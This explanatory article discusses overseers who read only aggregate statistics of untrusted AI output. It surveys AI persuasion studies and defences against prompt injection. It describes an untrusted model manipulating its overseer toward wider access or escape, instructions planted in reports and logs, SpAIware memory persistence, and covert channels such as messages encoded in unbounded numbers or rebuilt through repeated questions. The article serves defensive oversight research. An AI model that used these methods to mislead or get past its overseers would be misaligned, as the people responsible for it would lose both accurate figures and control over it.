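# Reading Only Aggregate Statistics of Untrusted AI Output

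## What does it mean to read only statistics of an AI's output?

Reading only aggregate statistics of an AI's output is a way for an overseer, either a person or a trusted system, to learn from a large body of text without reading it. The text may be meant to mislead. A separate program turns each piece into a simple value, such as yes or no, and the overseer sees only counts, averages or other figures computed from many such values.

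In the example used from here on, an untrusted model has written 10,000 reports, each assessing one piece of software, and the overseer wants to know what share of the software has a serious flaw. The overseer suspects that the model writes persuasively enough to convince a reader that, say, a certain flaw is harmless or that the model needs wider access to finish its work. So instead of reading the reports, or even a few hundred of them, the overseer asks for a single percentage.

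Collections of this kind already exist. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard that counts the candidate flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software, and the total was 37,966 on November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Stenberg (2026), who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that checking each report takes hours to days. Google stopped accepting some kinds of open-source vulnerability report after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

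The volume of AI output is reason enough to want statistics, but an overseer who is only short of time can still open any report that looks interesting. An overseer who fears being persuaded by the output must read only the statistics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent, and notes growing evidence that AI systems can produce content that does this. Here, manipulation means influence on the overseer that serves the text's author and works by misleading the overseer or bypassing their judgement.

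### Where the idea comes from

The idea has roots in proposals to confine an AI. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined the oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the problem that a skilled oracle might use its answers to trick or convince its controllers into giving it more control. One of the paper's two remedies, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the AI to a short list of permitted answers. A single percentage also has few possible values, but a program computes it from text that the AI wrote at length.

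Statistical offices publish tables and withhold the records behind them, partly because the law requires it, as Statistics Netherlands notes of its own case in *Statistical Disclosure Control*. The rules and methods for doing this are called disclosure control. According to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), the goal for tables is that nobody can use them to infer confidential information about a particular person or organisation. The handbook defines a frequency table as one in which each cell holds the number of respondents who fall into it. The overseer's percentage comes from a very small frequency table, with one cell for flawed software and one for the rest.

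Statistical offices use aggregates to protect records from prying readers, whereas the overseer uses them to protect the reader from records that a hostile author may have written. A figure that depends little on any single record serves both purposes, so some of the mathematics carries over, including differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. This mathematics does not ensure accuracy, and a table that protects every respondent's privacy can still be wrong if the respondents lied.

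### Four steps from text to decision

The path from the text to the overseer's decision has four steps: record, extractor, aggregate and overseer. Each can fail in its own way.

A record is one item of the corpus, the whole body of untrusted text. In the example it is one report, and the simplest failure is a false report. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerability entries from a single online code repository (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The entries had reached the US government's official database, so anyone counting entries there would have counted them as flaws. Stenberg describes a report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up.

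A record can also mislead without being fabricated. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software, reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. A count of serious flaws in this sample would have been 1,752 based on the model's ratings, whereas the reviewers confirmed 1,094. These figures are not evidence of deceit, because a model that honestly used a looser definition of "serious" could have produced them.

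The extractor is the model or program that reads a record and turns it into a value of a fixed type. Papers on AI security often call it the quarantined model. Researchers already use extractors for ordinary work. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that gave 536 scientific papers to each of two language models, one paper per call. The prompt ruled out explanation, commentary and new categories, and software checked each answer against a fixed format. All 536 papers yielded valid output, for well under $10 per model. At that rate, 10,000 documents of similar length would cost less than $190. Valid here means only that the output had the right form. Some values were wrong, and some of those errors may have come from faulty conversion of the papers' PDF files before the models read them.

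An attacker can cause that kind of misreading on purpose. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) studies office documents whose machine-extracted text differs from what a person sees on the page. In one of its experiments, three current models received the misleading text along with a neutral question, such as what total was due on an invoice. Every model gave the attacker's chosen answer in all ten trials of each scenario, and none questioned it, even when a spreadsheet total was a thousand times too large. When the models received text from a clean version of the document, all their answers were right. So the models reasoned correctly from bad input, and the attack needed no hidden command.

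Prompt injection does use a command, planted in data, to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the data as one string, and nothing stops the data from containing a request of its own. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bug report that opens with a plausible complaint about an insecure login system, followed by a request to create a file called backdoor.py. A model assigned to fix the reported bugs starts to create the file. In the running example, a report could describe a serious flaw in detail and end with an instruction for any model reading it to answer "no serious flaw".

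The aggregate is the statistic computed from all the extracted values, and its problems usually come from the choice of statistic. A count of yes-or-no answers gives every report the same small weight, but one extreme value can greatly change an average of unrestricted numbers. If each report also estimates the damage a flaw could do, a single estimate of a trillion dollars raises the mean of 10,000 reports by $100 million. The result also depends on definitions. Anthropic's dashboard lets visitors filter flaws by severity according to Claude, the reviewing firm or the software's maintainer, so the number of "serious" flaws depends on whose assessment the visitor selects. Duplicates are another source of error, and Stenberg finds that several people run the same tools and send in the same bug.

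In the last step, the overseer acts on the figure, and can still undo the protection. A surprising percentage makes it very tempting to open the ten worst reports to find out why, which exposes the overseer to the text. Asking hundreds of follow-up questions also exposes the overseer to what the text says, but more slowly.

### Exposure and false figures

An untrusted AI's output can harm the overseer in two ways. One is exposure, where the text itself influences the overseer through its arguments, tone, or choice of what to mention. The other is a false figure, a wrong number that the overseer believes. Either can occur without the other. For example, a report may lead its reader to a bad decision even if every sentence in it is true. A false report that persuades nobody may still make a count wrong by adding one to it.

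Replacing an AI's text with statistics greatly reduces the reader's exposure to instructions hidden in the text, but does not by itself prevent false figures. In their work on prompt injection, Jacob and colleagues allow only four types of value to pass from the quarantined model to the model that takes actions: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. An attacker can't write their own command in any of these types. In their online shopping system, the quarantined model reduces each customer review to two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. A review can no longer order the shopping model to buy something, but a fake review can still get the highest support score. The paper does not try to stop attacks that use false inputs.

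*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with a similar remaining risk. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. The most a malicious file can do is be misclassified as an invoice, and the attacker could have got the same result by supplying a real one. That is tolerable for software that gathers invoices for an accounting department, but not for an overseer who wants to know how many records are of a certain kind, because each misclassified record makes the count less reliable.

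### Bits and channels

The protection against exposure is only partial, because the author of the reports still has some influence over the percentage. Bits, the unit of information theory, measure how much can get through. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as a fair coin toss, and k bits distinguish 2^k messages. Picking an answer from 1,024 possibilities takes 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024.

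A channel is any route by which one party's choices reach another, and its capacity is the most information it can carry. For example, a lamp that a neighbour either lights or leaves dark each evening has a capacity of one bit per evening.

In the running example, a report of 3,000 characters, stored at 8 bits per character, takes up 24,000 bits, and the whole corpus takes up 240 million. If the extractor reduces each report to yes or no and the overseer sees the full list of answers, the list can hold 10,000 bits, enough for a paragraph of 1,250 characters. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of such lists for this reason. If the overseer instead sees only the number of flawed pieces of software, there are 10,001 possible values, from 0 to 10,000, which can carry at most log₂(10,001) ≈ 13.3 bits. Rounding to a whole percentage leaves 101 possible values, or less than 6.7 bits. Most of the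 reduction comes from the fixed type of the answers, but aggregation is needed to get from a readable message to a handful of bits.

These totals add up over repeated questions, so a hundred rounded percentages could carry up to 666 bits. They cover only the intended route and leave out any covert channel, such as the time an answer takes to arrive. They also measure how many different messages the author can send, not whether those messages are true, so a false 3% takes as many bits as a true one.

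### How much of the corpus the adversary wrote

The danger of false figures depends mostly on how much of the corpus the adversary controls. Suppose the adversary wrote m of the n reports, the extractor reads every report correctly and separately, and a share h of the honest reports describe a serious flaw. The published share then falls within a range of width m/n, from (1 − m/n)h to (1 − m/n)h + m/n, and the adversary chooses where. If about one in five of the honest reports describes a serious flaw, the results for 10,000 reports are as follows.

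| Reports the adversary wrote | Lowest possible figure | Highest possible figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00% | 20.01% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 28% |
| 4,000 | 12% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 100% |

Work on prompt injection often assumes that an adversary controls a single record. That assumption would fit the example if the model were honest and one software project had planted a misleading passage in its own code, which then ended up in the report on that project. A yes-or-no count would hardly change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore suggest combining the separate answers with operations that withstand tampering with individual inputs. They also have the model process each document separately, so that one document cannot affect how it reads another. This separation matters for the table above because, if one call to the extractor read a hundred reports together, a single injected report could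 dictate a hundred values, in effect multiplying the adversary's share of the corpus by a hundred.

A hostile minority is the case to expect when several models wrote the reports and one of them is untrustworthy, or when outsiders can submit their own records. The damage is limited, but the limit may be too loose to be useful. For example, with 4,000 reports, the adversary can make a fifth look like a majority.

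In the running example as stated, one untrusted model wrote everything, as is also the case with the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the worst-case assumption that the oracle has unlimited intelligence and will choose whichever permitted output helps it escape. Averaging is no defence because the corpus contains no honest reports to outweigh the false ones, so the model can produce any percentage. A correction has to come from outside the corpus. For example, the 62.4% in Anthropic's figures could not have been calculated from the model's own severity ratings. Reviewers had to reproduce the flaws and judge their severity afresh.

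## How strongly does AI-written text influence its readers?

When one untrusted model has written every report, aggregate statistics don't protect readers against false figures. The remaining reason to use them is that people don't have to read the model's text, which helps only if reading it is dangerous. Since 2025, researchers have tested that assumption in large randomised experiments on how much AI-written text changes people's minds.

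Most of these experiments measure persuasion of any kind, not just manipulation. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that honest persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. The overseer still has cause to worry about honest persuasion, since true statements can also mislead.

### How far opinions move

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults for conversations with 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The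 researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Some participants in these experiments only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which is more relevant here because an overseer would read reports rather than chat with their author. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. This means that the messages alone moved opinions by about seven points, a large effect for a minute's reading.

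Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, then compared several leading models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The humans included world champion debaters and professional canvassers, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

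| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI also did better when money was involved. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

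Much of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study's follow-up, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. The decline helps an overseer who can wait before deciding or reverse a decision later, but not one who approves a request for wider access the same day.

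Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), with nine experiments on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them one way. In half of these conversations, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Other participants read cards with one-sided arguments.

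The model was most effective on investments, where it beat the cards both at strengthening people's existing beliefs and at reversing them. It was least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. In the policy conversations, the instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief. Although this is only correlational evidence, it suggests that an overseer can't judge how dangerous a report is by how manipulative it sounds.

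### What made the text persuasive

The number of factual claims predicted persuasion best. The 2025 experiments compared eight instructions, including ones to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction, to give facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

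The 2026 team tested this explanation by limiting the AI's length and speed. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half. Held to the debaters' length and speed, the AI made only about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. A written report has no such limit, and the overseer's corpus of 10,000 reports could contain hundreds of thousands of claims.

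Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving the models a participant's initial views, or training them on data about age, gender and politics, added an average of 0.43 points, and no personalisation method added more than one point.

More persuasive text was often less accurate. Overall, 81% of the checked claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason the text was persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive.

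Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing the errors. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. An overseer who plans to read the reports and spot the lies therefore has little evidence that this will work.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling a model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Neither remedy would help the overseer in the example much, because an untrusted model may ignore the instruction and a correction has to come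 from somebody who already knows the truth.

### What a bare number removes

An overseer who reads only a single percentage sees one factual claim, without the conversation, the personal appeal, or the tone. That claim will influence the overseer far more than one claim among 37 would, because the overseer asked for it and a decision depends on it. At 0.30 points per claim, it would hardly move anybody, but that rate comes from arguments with many claims, most of which the listener never asked for.

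Statistics can persuade without a story. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to give facts worked better than any of the seven others, including the one to tell stories. The human persuaders of 2026 who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on information. Both comparisons concern whole conversations, but a 2015 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Simon Zebregs and colleagues compared statistical and narrative evidence more directly, in health messages. It found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Removing the stories therefore takes away some of the push towards action, but leaves the overseer with a form of evidence that people readily believe.

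The wording of a figure also affects how people respond to it. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome. Training may not help, since a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that presenting the results of two lung cancer treatments as survival rates or as death rates swayed physicians about as much as it swayed patients.

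In the running example, "3% of the software has a serious flaw", "97% has no serious flaw" and "300 programs have a serious flaw" could all describe the same result, and the overseer may well react to them differently. The model that wrote the reports can't choose the wording, because the overseer's own program prints the figure. Framing is therefore mostly a source of unintentional error here, and printing both percentages should reduce it. But if the overseer lets the untrusted model suggest how to present the results, the model could use framing to manipulate the overseer.

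Letting the model suggest what to measure is even riskier. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, analyse a data set with an AI agent and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should keep an advisory programme. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. One decision, as Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

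The agent argued honestly for its assigned option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent also argued for one of the two final recommendations, again chosen by coin flip, but the effect was only 17 percentage points and may have been due to chance. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the choice of statistics. An overseer who reads only numbers could be steered in the same way if the untrusted model helps decide which numbers to compute.

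Most of the analysts didn't report this influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that even analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent favoured the other side.

Replacing the human overseer with a trusted AI system would not remove the problem. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), AI agents analysed identical numbers presented as evidence on different topics. They concluded that an effect existed most often when an effect matched the model's prior beliefs about the topic, and least often when it contradicted them.

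### Does the evidence apply to an overseer?

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public giving their opinions on politics, with nothing at stake. The 50 analysts are the closest match to an overseer, but an imperfect one. They knew statistics but not farming, as Wright points out, and they had no reason to distrust the agent. Both options were also defensible, so following the agent's advice was not a mistake.

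A suspicious reader might resist influence better, though knowing that the text comes from an AI doesn't seem to help. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with people about matters of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise. Some participants believed they were talking to a person, and others knew it was an AI. Those who knew were persuaded more. They also argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind. An overseer has the stronger warning that the AI may be hostile, and these studies did not test the effect of such a warning.

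The measured effects are also far smaller than the total control that some theoretical arguments assume. A shift of 13 points leaves most people thinking roughly what they thought before. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, by contrast, describes an oracle intelligent enough to pick whichever answer will get it released, and no experiment has shown influence close to that.

This gap may mean that people are hard to control with words and that theorists have overestimated the danger. The 2025 experiments partly support this reading. Their fitted trend predicts that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.59 points of persuasion, although the researchers got larger gains by changing how they trained and instructed the models. Results outside survey experiments are smaller still. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*,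 gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working in the real world as it does in studies.

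The experiments may instead understate the danger to an overseer. Kalla's experiment also included a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes about ten times as much as the eight weeks of stealth persuasion did, or 21 percentage points on the yes-or-no question. Kalla concludes that survey experiments overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into such conversations. But an overseer whose job is to read the model's reports has to read its arguments, much like a participant in a survey experiment. The overseer may also need only a small shift in confidence. A 200-word message achieved a shift of seven points, which would take someone from 85% confidence past the 90% at which they would grant the model wider access. The models in these experiments were also arguing for positions that researchers had assigned them, rather than pursuing their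 own goals against a reader they had studied.

The evidence on current models supports treating AI text as a strong source of bias, but not as something that takes over its reader. It doesn't establish how much more persuasive future models might become. If human psychology limits how persuasive text can be, the overseer could read the reports like a lobbyist's briefing, then hear the opposing case and wait a few weeks before deciding. If the limit is the ability of today's models, these precautions could fail without warning as models improve, and the overseer would have to avoid the text altogether.

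## Can the model that reads the text be taken over?

An overseer who doesn't read the text still needs something to read it. If that reader is a language model, hostile text can take it over, and no known prompt or training method rules this out. The more dependable defences are therefore designed for the case where whoever wrote the text controls the model completely. They allow the model to do almost nothing except return a number or a yes or no.

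*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests language models that read computer logs for security teams, with an attacker's instructions planted in the logs. With a naive prompt, the instructions worked 26.6% of the time on average. Better prompts and cleaned-up input lowered the rate to 13.2%, and constraining the model's output lowered it only to 11.8%. These averages understate the risk, because an attacker can pick the best method. When the task was to summarise the logs, one method worked 96% of the time against the naive prompt and 75% against a more structured one. When the task was to recommend a response, a successful attack made the model recommend "no action required" for a confirmed intrusion. A hostile report would corrupt the overseer's count in the same way if it made the extractor answer "no serious flaw".

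The summarising results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, and newer models resist attacks better. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues found in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) that a standard set of attacks no longer worked on recent models. But after they rewrote the attacks, about 17% succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.

A low success rate for known attacks is also weak evidence that the next attack will fail. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them. One of the twelve was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to signal that the model shouldn't obey it. Dongol proves that marking alone can't guarantee safety. For any marking that keeps different texts distinct, there is a possible model that obeys the marked text exactly as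 another model obeys the raw text, so spotlighting is safe only if the model in use doesn't behave this way.

### Separating the reader from the actor

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's instructions, makes plans and uses tools such as email. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. When the plan needs something from the text, such as an email address, the quarantined model's answer goes into a variable. The privileged model can use the variable's name but never sees its contents, and ordinary software fills in the address when the email goes out.

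In the running example, the overseer takes the place of the privileged model. Taking tools away from the model that reads the text prevents much harm. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a test with 649 attacks, all of which had succeeded against a single agent that both read and acted. When a separate agent without the dangerous tools did the reading, two of the 649 attacks (0.31%) still worked. Passing the text on in a structured format without separating the agents left 14.18% working, and using both measures left none.

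A reader without tools can still give a wrong answer. Dongol writes that in a dual-model design, an injection can't add tool calls and can only corrupt an answer, which the plan then uses. In Dongol's example, an assistant gives the quarantined model an incoming email and the user's private notes and asks for a draft reply. The injected model copies the notes into the draft, and the assistant sends it. Willison later acknowledged a flaw in the original pattern and welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that checks where data may go at each step of a plan. The overseer can avoid this leak more simply by giving the extractor one report, one question and nothing confidential.

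However, hiding the answer in a variable doesn't help the overseer, who wants to know the answer. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of systems with several agents, includes a version in which the quarantined model writes a summary for the privileged model to read. The quarantined model's prompt forbids long quotations, web addresses from untrusted sources and anything that looks like a command. But this works only if the model obeys its prompt while reading hostile text. If that text takes over the model, the summary can persuade the overseer just as the original text could.

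### One extractor per record

In the invoice-sorting design of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a separate model reads each file. This design is a special case of the dual-model pattern and is better suited to statistics. They call it map-reduce, after a method for spreading a large computation over many machines. The map step produces the restricted values, and the reduce step combines them. The reduce step can be an ordinary program. It can also be a language model with tools if the system first checks that no value could contain an instruction, for instance by accepting only numbers.

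For the overseer, the map step means calling the extractor 10,000 times. In each call, the context (the text a model has in front of it when it answers) contains only the same fixed question and one report. Software accepts only "yes" or "no", and an ordinary program counts the answers. No language model sees more than one report at a time, and none needs to see the total.

If the program drops invalid answers, a hostile report can avoid being counted by making the extractor return nonsense. The overseer should therefore publish the number of invalid answers alongside the percentage, which gives the extractor three possible outputs instead of two.

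Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the value of separate contexts with software that screens job applications. If one model reads all the résumés together, an applicant can hide an instruction in their own to ignore candidates who worked for a certain company. If a separate model scores each résumé, the applicant can still inflate their own score but can't lower anyone else's.

Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, measured what happens without this separation. To save money, some services put several users' questions into one call to a model. Yue and Yao built batches of five questions and added to one question an instruction that applied to all five, such as to subtract 1 from every answer. Averaged across attack types, these instructions succeeded between 62.8% and 96.8% of the time, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, the instructions that targeted the reasoning cut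 accuracy on mathematics questions from 92.0% to 24.6%. Increasing the batch to ten questions lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points for every model.

The seven models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. The more accurate ones also tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because they were better at following instructions of any kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a partial exception, and telling it to treat each question independently brought the attack success rate below 2%. So a good model with a good prompt may be able to resist injections in a shared context. But that rate was measured only against 150 known instructions, whereas separate contexts remove the route by which one record can affect another. If a single extractor read the overseer's whole corpus and output a percentage, one successful injection could set that percentage to anything.

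Because each extractor sees only one report, it can't detect when forty others describe the same bug. The overseer can find some of these duplicates by extracting more values, such as the number of the affected file and the line where the flaw begins, and having an ordinary program look for matches.

The contexts also have to be completely separate. Dongol models SpAIware, a real attack on ChatGPT in which a document or web page made the model save an instruction to its long-term memory. Each later conversation started afresh but then loaded the memory, including the instruction. An extractor that shares memory between calls, or can read notes from earlier ones, would have the same weakness.

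Separation therefore limits the damage to one value when an attacker controls only one record among many. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that an attacker must control a substantial fraction of the inputs to skew an aggregate reliably, though the exact amount depends on the statistic. But the untrusted model in the running example wrote all 10,000 reports, so it can put the same injection in each one and take over every extractor separately.

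### From a review to two integers

Jacob and colleagues call their method, which lets only safe types of value through, "type-directed privilege separation". They tested it on three systems, including the shopping agent that receives each customer review only as two scores.

The agent turns the user's request into a search and opens a product page. For each review, it calls the quarantined model, which returns the support and relevance scores as whole numbers from 0 to 10. The model provider's software forces the output into this format. The agent then takes the median of each set of scores and counts the reviews, so that it can give less weight to a small sample. To decide whether to buy, it uses these figures and the parts of the page that customers didn't write.

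Jacob and colleagues tested the agent by adding a fake safety alert to one review of the product the user wanted. The alert claimed that the product was a banned substance and told the agent to leave the page. The attack worked on the undefended agent for 31.7% of the products that agent would otherwise have chosen, and never worked on the defended agent.

In the second system, an agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of times from a fixed set of slots. The attack was an email asking for the user's calendar, including private descriptions of events.

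The third system fixes software bugs and needs a more elaborate set of values. The quarantined model reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, the likely scale of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code, by file and line number. A planning model uses these values to write three repair plans. A judge that has seen the bug report then picks one and returns only its number. If the judge is taken over, it can choose the worst of the three plans but can't add another.

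| System | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots contain most of what the agent needs, but it made bug fixing much worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the natural-language detail that matters in real bug reports, which no list of categories fully replaces. An overseer should expect a similar pattern, with little loss when asking "does this report describe a serious flaw?" and a large loss when asking "what is wrong with this software, and why?"

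Choosing the values also took work, and Jacob and colleagues did considerable testing on a separate set of bugs before they settled on the bug-fixing system's format. An overseer who read a sample of the untrusted reports to refine the extractor's question would give up the protection. Reading reports on similar software from a trusted source would be safer.

### Letting the overseer choose the questions

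In the shopping system, the designer fixes the two scores in advance. Untrusted Content Masking, which Nikolić and colleagues built for agents that use websites, lets the agent ask new questions as it works. The system replaces each untrusted part of a page, such as a comment or a review, with a labelled placeholder. The agent can then ask a quarantined model any question about a placeholder, but it has to specify the type of answer: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, a date or a choice from a list.

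The quarantined model writes a few sentences of reasoning before each answer, and the software passes on only the answer. The reasoning would help an overseer understand why a count looks strange, but a model that has been taken over can write anything there, so the reasoning is as dangerous to read as the report itself.

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether agents could still do their work under these restrictions. They built ten websites with ten tasks each, and half the tasks required information from the hidden parts. The three models they tested did about as well on these 100 tasks with masking as without it, at a median cost of 1.05 to 1.84 times the baseline. They also tested agents on 41 task templates on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agents still solved most of these, but four templates needed free text, such as a contributor's name or email address, which none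 of the permitted types can carry.

For such cases, the system falls back on a person who reads and approves each piece of text before the agent sees it. This restored the agents' full performance, but it does not help an overseer who is trying to avoid reading the text.

In a separate security test, Nikolić and colleagues planted attacks in GitLab pages. The attacks had 12 different goals, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's key to the user's account. None succeeded against masking, compared with about 17% against no defence and 8% against a defensive prompt. When the researchers deliberately labelled one attacked part of the page as trusted, the success rate against masking rose to about 6%. The overseer's task is easier in this respect because every report is untrusted, so there is no need to decide which parts to trust.

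The system also allows at most five questions about each placeholder and ten options in each list. Without such limits, an agent could use multiple-choice questions to rebuild the hidden text letter by letter, including any instructions it contains.

### What the restriction guarantees

Both systems guarantee that no free text passes from the reader to the actor. Whatever a record contains, the extractor can only output one value from a set that somebody else defined. If the set is "yes" and "no", even an attacker who completely controls the extractor can only choose between those two. This guarantee is much stronger than a low measured attack success rate because it depends on the software that checks the output, not on how well the extractor resists attacks.

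The risk also depends on the size of the set of allowed values. Jacob and colleagues argue that a whole number can't contain an injected command, because a command needs text. This is convincing for a score from 0 to 10, but a whole number of unlimited length can encode any message at three digits per character, and a capable model might decode it. A decimal with unlimited digits has the same problem. Untrusted Content Masking requires a minimum and a maximum for every number, which solves the problem for whole numbers. For decimals, the overseer should also fix the number of digits.

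Neither system guarantees that the value is true. Jacob and colleagues do not claim to prevent deception. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the attacker can make the quarantined model return any value of the requested type, and they treat the resulting errors as a known limitation. When they searched for such attacks, most of the false values they found only stopped the agent from finishing its task, but two could make it do something harmful, such as changing the wrong software project.

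The 0% figures don't account for false values, which are the main danger for the overseer. The calendar test counted an attack as successful only if the agent's emails revealed private event details, and the bug-fixing test only if an extra file appeared. A false meeting time or a wrong line number would not have counted.

A hostile author often gains little by taking over the extractor, because lying in the text works just as well. A model can get its report counted as "no serious flaw" by writing that the software is fine, and an extractor that follows its instructions perfectly will output "no".

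Capture does matter when an honest report quotes a hostile passage from the software it describes. It also matters when the question is about the text itself, such as how many reports request wider access for the model. An uncaptured extractor could count these reports correctly even if their author is hostile, because the requests are in the text. An injection could make the extractor miss them. For simple questions like this, the overseer can use an ordinary program that searches for certain words. Such a program doesn't follow instructions in the text, although an author who knows the words can avoid them.

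### Controlling what happens to the answer

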